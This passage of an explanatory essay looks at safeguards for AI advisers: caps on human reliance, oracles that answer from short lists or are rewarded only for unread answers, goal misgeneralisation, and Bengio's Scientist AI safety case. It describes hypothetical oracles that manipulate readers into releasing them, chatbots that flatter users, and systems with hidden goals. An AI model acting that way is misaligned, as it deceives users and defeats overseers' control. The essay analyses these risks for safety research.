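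The economic part depends more on direct access. A company still needs its accounts department if somebody has to copy every payment out of a chat window. Baum describes a gradual takeover scenario in which people let language models run industrial, military and infrastructure systems directly, until removing the automation would cause serious failures and suffering. With a text-only interface, the closest equivalent would be an organisation that has kept its staff but can't do its work when the chatbot is down.

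Competition might also lead companies to drop the text-only interface. If a company's managers spend a week discussing advice that a rival's software acts on within seconds, the company may lose business until it removes the managers from the process. It could do this out of fear of falling behind, even if nobody there trusted the software completely.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* doubts that all of humanity would lose power in this way. Even if wages disappeared, people would still own companies and other property, and AI systems could invest on their behalf. Governments could also tax AI systems' earnings. The more likely result is that a small number of owners, executives and officials would hold most of the power. The notes estimate that everyone losing power, even though developers have made AI systems do what people intend, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration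 of power or a catastrophe from systems that pursue other aims. They present this figure as a guess, but they are right to distinguish between everyone losing power and a few people gaining it. If all of a country's officials relied on one chatbot, the people who control it could gain enormous power.

The notes also raise the possibility that handing over decisions is not bad in itself. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI system that reliably served their interests might govern better. Oberman's benevolent oracle is a smaller example, in which the results are good but the person can no longer guarantee them. Someone who cares only about results may accept that loss of control. It becomes harder to accept if nobody can tell whether the system still serves people's interests, or if people have forgotten how to manage without it.

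Another objection is that people could respond to the problem as it emerges. A sudden takeover might leave no time to react, whereas gradual change gives people years to study it and strong reasons to act. This argument is good where the damage is visible, as it would be if unemployment rose. It is weaker for reliance, where people may see satisfied users and fewer mistakes until the model gives wrong advice. The argument also assumes that enough people keep the skills to do the work themselves again.

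In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a related criticism from sociology, that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes each problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. In them, societies slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected new technology. Jedlička stresses that people respond to what they believe is happening. For example, a rumour that a bank will fail can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. One widely reported accident could similarly make operators everywhere stop trusting chatbots, including good ones.

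Oberman's equation has the same gap, since anger and fear never reduce reliance in it. But Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong the opposition would be, and some people might fight to keep a chatbot, as GPT-4o's users did.

The notes also contain a more favourable version of the argument, with about 20 leading AI companies competing and several groups of countries developing their own systems. Users prefer assistants that flatter them and play down bad news, companies sell more of these, and users' beliefs change to justify the choice. No AI system in this story seeks power. The process resembles Oberman's reward for approval, but selection happens through the market, and a company that made its chatbot more honest would lose customers. The notes rate the story as possibly plausible, which seems about right, since it depends on buyers ignoring good evidence for a long time.

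### Do training and rotation work as a cap?

Organisations that run critical systems already control how their staff work, so they could limit reliance on the chatbot in ways that ordinary users can't. In Oberman's terms, a rule caps reliance only if no conversation with the chatbot can loosen it.

The ban on phones in missile launch centres still works very well however much crew members rely on a chatbot at home, because they can't ask it anything on duty. They can still bring in beliefs they formed before their shift.

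Training does not put a firm limit on the harm. An instructor can tell operators to check every answer, but whether they do so on a quiet night two years later depends on habit, which their conversations with the chatbot change. Training does help with the loss of skill, which Oberman's safeguards don't address. Regular simulator sessions without the chatbot would give the woman at the dam practice in making decisions herself, and would show her employer how good she still was. If her success rate fell from 95 per cent to 80, her employer could find out before an emergency.

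Simulators could also provide the feedback that made people more sceptical in the experiments. An instructor could have the chatbot recommend a dangerous setting, then show each operator whether she caught it. That might lower her reliance for a while, but she would have to repeat the exercise often enough to offset the reliance that builds up through everyday use.

Rotating operators is more like a reset, because the old operator's habits leave with her. Moving staff every year would be far too slow in Oberman's example, where reliance approaches its peak within 64 questions. A new operator may also rely on the chatbot already, because she used it in her last job or learned the work from the person she is replacing. Frequent moves also leave the organisation with less experience of its own dam, and a newcomer who doesn't know the river may have more reason to ask the chatbot.

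Memory resets for software have a similar weakness. Deleting a chatbot's record of past conversations removes what it knows about the user, but the user remembers the conversations. If her habit of asking carries over to the next session, the gain from building that habit can continue beyond 15 rounds.

A rule about when staff may use the chatbot would come closer to a true cap on reliance. Suppose the dam's owner makes it unavailable for four decisions out of five, chosen by a schedule that operators can't change. Reliance across all decisions can't exceed 20 per cent, however persuasive the chatbot is. Operators would also stay in practice by making the other decisions themselves. But the owner would lose good advice as well as bad, and the cap wouldn't protect anyone if the chatbot happened to be available during the flood. The owner would do better to base the limit on the harm a decision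 could cause, and to require a calculation from a separate source before anyone opens a gate above a campsite.

The people who write and enforce such rules may use the same chatbot. Oberman points out that an institution's cap may therefore not stay independent of the system it is meant to limit. A supervisor might ask the chatbot whether the schedule is still necessary. An instructor who has it write the simulator exercises may end up testing operators only on emergencies it already handles well.

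## Would a narrower channel than free text be safer?

A chat window looks like a narrow opening, but a great deal can pass through it. Engineers measure what a channel can carry in *bits*. If a model has to choose one of $N$ possible outputs, its choice carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits. A yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit, and a choice among 16 fixed answers carries 4. For a free-text answer of 500 tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000 possible tokens, the limit is

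$$500 \times \log_2 100{,}000 \approx 8{,}300 \text{ bits}.$$

This is an upper bound, since most of those sequences would be gibberish. But 500 tokens are still easily enough for an argument, a false alarm and some flattery. Length seems to matter, since the AI persuaders lost their lead over coached debaters when they were limited to human length and speed.

Limiting the number of bits in a message doesn't limit the damage the message can do, though. Suppose the dam's owner restricts the chatbot to 16 gate settings, one of which is "Open spillway gate 3 to 40 per cent." A four-bit message is enough to flood the campsite. The radiologists who went along with wrong suggestions had also seen only a category for each mammogram.

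### Oracles that might manipulate people

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analysed ways to control an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions, and concluded that even such a system presents considerable challenges. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke made the problem as hard as they could by assuming that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it earns its highest reward by escaping human control, and that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. An oracle that maximises reward would give that answer.

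"Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles" proposes two designs. A *low-bandwidth oracle* has to choose its answer from a short list, so it can't give a dangerous one. A *counterfactual oracle* is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so it would gain nothing by writing a dangerous one, though it could.

Armstrong and O'Rourke argue that a design that is safe in the hardest case is also safe in easier ones. Their argument holds for manipulation but not for honest mistakes, which neither design is meant to prevent.

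### Choosing from a short list

One of their examples is a question about which company's shares will do best over the next week. With 16 companies, it would work like this:

1. People write the list, after satisfying themselves that no answer on it could lead to the oracle's release.
2. The oracle picks one company.
3. People read the name and may buy the shares.
4. A week later, they rank the companies by performance and give the oracle its reward. Nothing that happens afterwards counts.

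The reward is

$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1},$$

where $|L|$ is the number of answers on the list and $r(o)$ is the rank of the chosen company. Picking the best company earns 1, picking the fourth best earns $12/15 = 0.8$, and picking the worst earns nothing.

Step 3 is the weak point. If investors rush to buy whatever the oracle names, the oracle can earn a high reward by naming almost anything. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely by announcing it.

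Other questions are hard to score. If the oracle picks a research project to fund, nobody knows how well the others would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding a second project at random and basing the oracle's reward on how much better its choice turns out. People can judge this subjectively, but they have to fund two projects for each answer.

Another drawback of the list is that somebody has to think of the right answer in advance. The woman at the dam could ask which of 16 known faults explains a strange gauge reading, but she wouldn't learn about a fault that isn't on the list. She would also get no reasons or sources like those that helped the dermatology physicians catch wrong answers.

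People can't safely build longer answers out of short ones without further checks. Suppose they trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They could ask each of two oracles for half of the answer. This is safe if they can verify and reward the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise, two halves that are harmless on their own might combine into a dangerous message, and both oracles would gain from it.

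A single oracle could do the same over time if rewards after the next one also counted. About 2,080 four-bit answers carry as much information as the 500-token reply, and an operator who asked ten questions a shift would receive that many in 208 shifts. Over long use, the protection therefore depends as much on the rule that only the next reward counts as on the length of the list of allowed answers.

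### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

A counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length. Suppose the woman at the dam asks for tomorrow's water level at noon:

1. The oracle outputs a number.
2. A random draw decides whether anyone will see it. One time in 100, say, software hides it, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an *erasure*.
3. The other 99 times, the oracle's episode ends immediately with a reward of zero, and only then does she read the number.
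4. After an erasure, the software waits until noon the next day, reads the gauge and scores the hidden number.

The reward is

$$R = I_E\,S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the true level, $o$ is the oracle's answer and $S$ is a scoring rule. One suitable rule is $-(F-o)^2$. If the oracle predicts 52 metres and the gauge shows 50, it scores $-4$. Its expected score after an erasure is

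$$-\mathrm{Var}(F \mid E) - \big(\mathbb{E}[F \mid E] - o\big)^2.$$

The first term is uncertainty that the oracle can't remove. The second term is zero only if the answer equals the level the oracle expects when nobody reads its forecast. An alarming number that would make her open the gate lowers the score after an erasure and doesn't affect it otherwise. Her approval and reliance don't affect the score either, which removes the incentive in Oberman's model.

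The forecast describes a world in which she never saw it. This is what she needs from a flood warning, because she wants to know what will happen if she does nothing. For other questions it can be misleading, as Armstrong and O'Rourke showed by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's prediction was hidden, a company made its usual profit. When it was public, the company made 70 per cent of its usual profit plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For a company that usually made 6, a prediction of 6 led to a profit of

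$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8.$$

The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones. An oracle rewarded for accurate public predictions would have announced 10.5 for the same company, because the announcement would have made the profit 10.5. The counterfactual design deliberately gives up accuracy gained by causing the predicted outcome. But a network that outputs one number about a made-up company could hardly manipulate anyone, so the experiment illustrates the reward rule without testing the safety claim.

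Training this design takes many questions because the oracle learns only when its answer is erased. At one erasure per 100 questions, 500 scored answers would take 50,000 questions. Each erasure also withholds an answer that somebody wanted, such as a flood warning. If that person then asked a second oracle, the first could predict this, and its forecast would no longer describe a world without any warning.

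The design can be used to predict whether a medical treatment will work only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer is hidden. It can't be used for requests for advice, such as "What should I do about the reservoir?", because advice that nobody reads has no result to score.

### What the designs assume about training

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that an oracle pursues exactly the reward its designers wrote, but a trained system may not. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system behaves as intended during training and testing but has learned a different goal that shows only in later use. If a counterfactual oracle had learned the goal of making people consult it more often, hiding some of its answers wouldn't remove that goal. A short list of possible answers would at least limit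 how the oracle could pursue it. The list is therefore safer if training goes wrong, although the counterfactual oracle is more useful if it works as intended.

A limit on outputs is also easier to inspect than a network's goals. An auditor could compare each output with a list of 16 allowed answers, but finding out what goal a network has learned is an unsolved research problem. *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* favours a rule that advanced AI may only put output on a screen, because the rule is simple and outside auditors might be able to verify it. The essay concedes that turning such a system into an agent is probably not very hard.

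### True answers put to bad use

Neither design stops a malicious user. A burglar could ask a low-bandwidth oracle which of 16 houses will be empty on Saturday, and it would be rewarded for answering correctly. A counterfactual oracle would help him too, provided a camera could check the answer after an erasure. Both designs reward accuracy, regardless of how the reader uses the answer.

Restricting a model to a short list of allowed answers blocks long instructions, such as a laboratory protocol. But someone who already has a protocol and can't get it to work might only need to know which of its 16 steps went wrong.

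### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, leads a more ambitious attempt to build a safe adviser, called "Scientist AI", which he and his colleagues proposed in 2025. It would have a model that generates theories to explain data and a second part that uses those theories to answer questions, both with explicit estimates of uncertainty. They hope it could help scientists, check the actions of AI agents and assist research on safer AI.

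*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system). A text-only interface limits affordances. The proposed Scientist AI is meant to limit goal-directedness as well, so that it has no aim to pursue through its answers.

The central part of Scientist AI, the predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by Bengio's non-profit organisation LawZero, gives the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the predictor returns 0.05. A probability given to two decimal places has 101 possible values, so it carries less than 7 bits. The full system can also return an explanation in words, which widens the channel again.

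Under the plan, software would rewrite most of the training text as a record of who said what. For example, "The Sun revolves around the Earth" would become a record that Ptolemy wrote it, which is true even though the claim is false. The predictor should then learn from people's claims without treating them as facts or imitating the people who made them. The plan also requires that no effect of the predictor's answers influence its training. It would learn only from a fixed set of data, so training would not reward it for pleasing a user or making a forecast come true.

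This resembles the counterfactual oracle, and Fornasiere and colleagues credit Armstrong and O'Rourke's work. During training, they would ask how probable an event would be if the predictor gave a particular answer, and repeat the question for several answers. They say that ensuring the predictor evaluates such questions accurately is an open problem.

To prevent misuse, LawZero proposes a filter that uses the predictor. Suppose a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance. Before releasing that number, the system estimates how likely its release is to cause harm, compared with releasing nothing. If that estimate is 30 per cent, the system withholds the prediction. However, the same predictor produces both the answer and the harm estimate, so one mistake about the toxin could make both wrong.

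Fornasiere and colleagues accept that people could still misuse the system and that access would need restrictions. They suggest that a public version might refuse questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make LSD. This restriction would also block some of the questions that matter most in a crisis, including whether an enemy is about to attack.

### The safety case and the objections to it

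In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. By this they mean one that would carry too high a risk of serious harm even behind the filter. Their main result is

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \leq C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all the predictors that random starting values could produce are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training could multiply that share. As an example with invented numbers, if one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could make dangerous predictors at most 1,000 times more common, the chance of training producing one would be at most one in a million.

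The argument depends on $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ both being small, and nobody has measured either for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because the harms they consider would take many coordinated false answers, or very large errors, which a random network would almost never produce. They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because training never rewards an answer for its effects. This reasoning is plausible for an elaborate plot, but it applies much less to the dam, where a single wrong answer is enough, and they explicitly exclude honest mistakes.

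They also specify what the software that rewrites the training data must achieve, but not how to build it. Outside mathematics and science, most text consists of people's claims, so the predictor would rarely see a confirmed fact about politics or human relationships. They argue that the predictor must estimate whether each claim is true in order to explain why people made it. They assume this will work, and say that experiments need to test the assumption.

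A system that never acts may also learn less about causes. Data can show that two things occur together without showing which one causes the other, and scientists often find out by changing one of them. Scientist AI could learn from experiments people have already done, but it couldn't run new ones. If that made it less capable than an agent, companies would have a commercial reason to choose the agent.

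A predictor without goals can also become part of a system that has goals. The dam's owner could write a short program that queries the predictor for the probability of a flood at every gate setting from 0 to 100 per cent, then moves the gate to the setting with the lowest probability. The predictor would still only estimate probabilities, but the whole system would choose and carry out actions. Bengio and colleagues' proof does not cover the safety of such systems, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a current research direction.

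In January, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. The work since has been mostly theoretical. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate the main components at scale. Nobody seems to have published a test of a complete Scientist AI, so it is still unknown how accurate it would be and how much less useful it would be than an ordinary chatbot.
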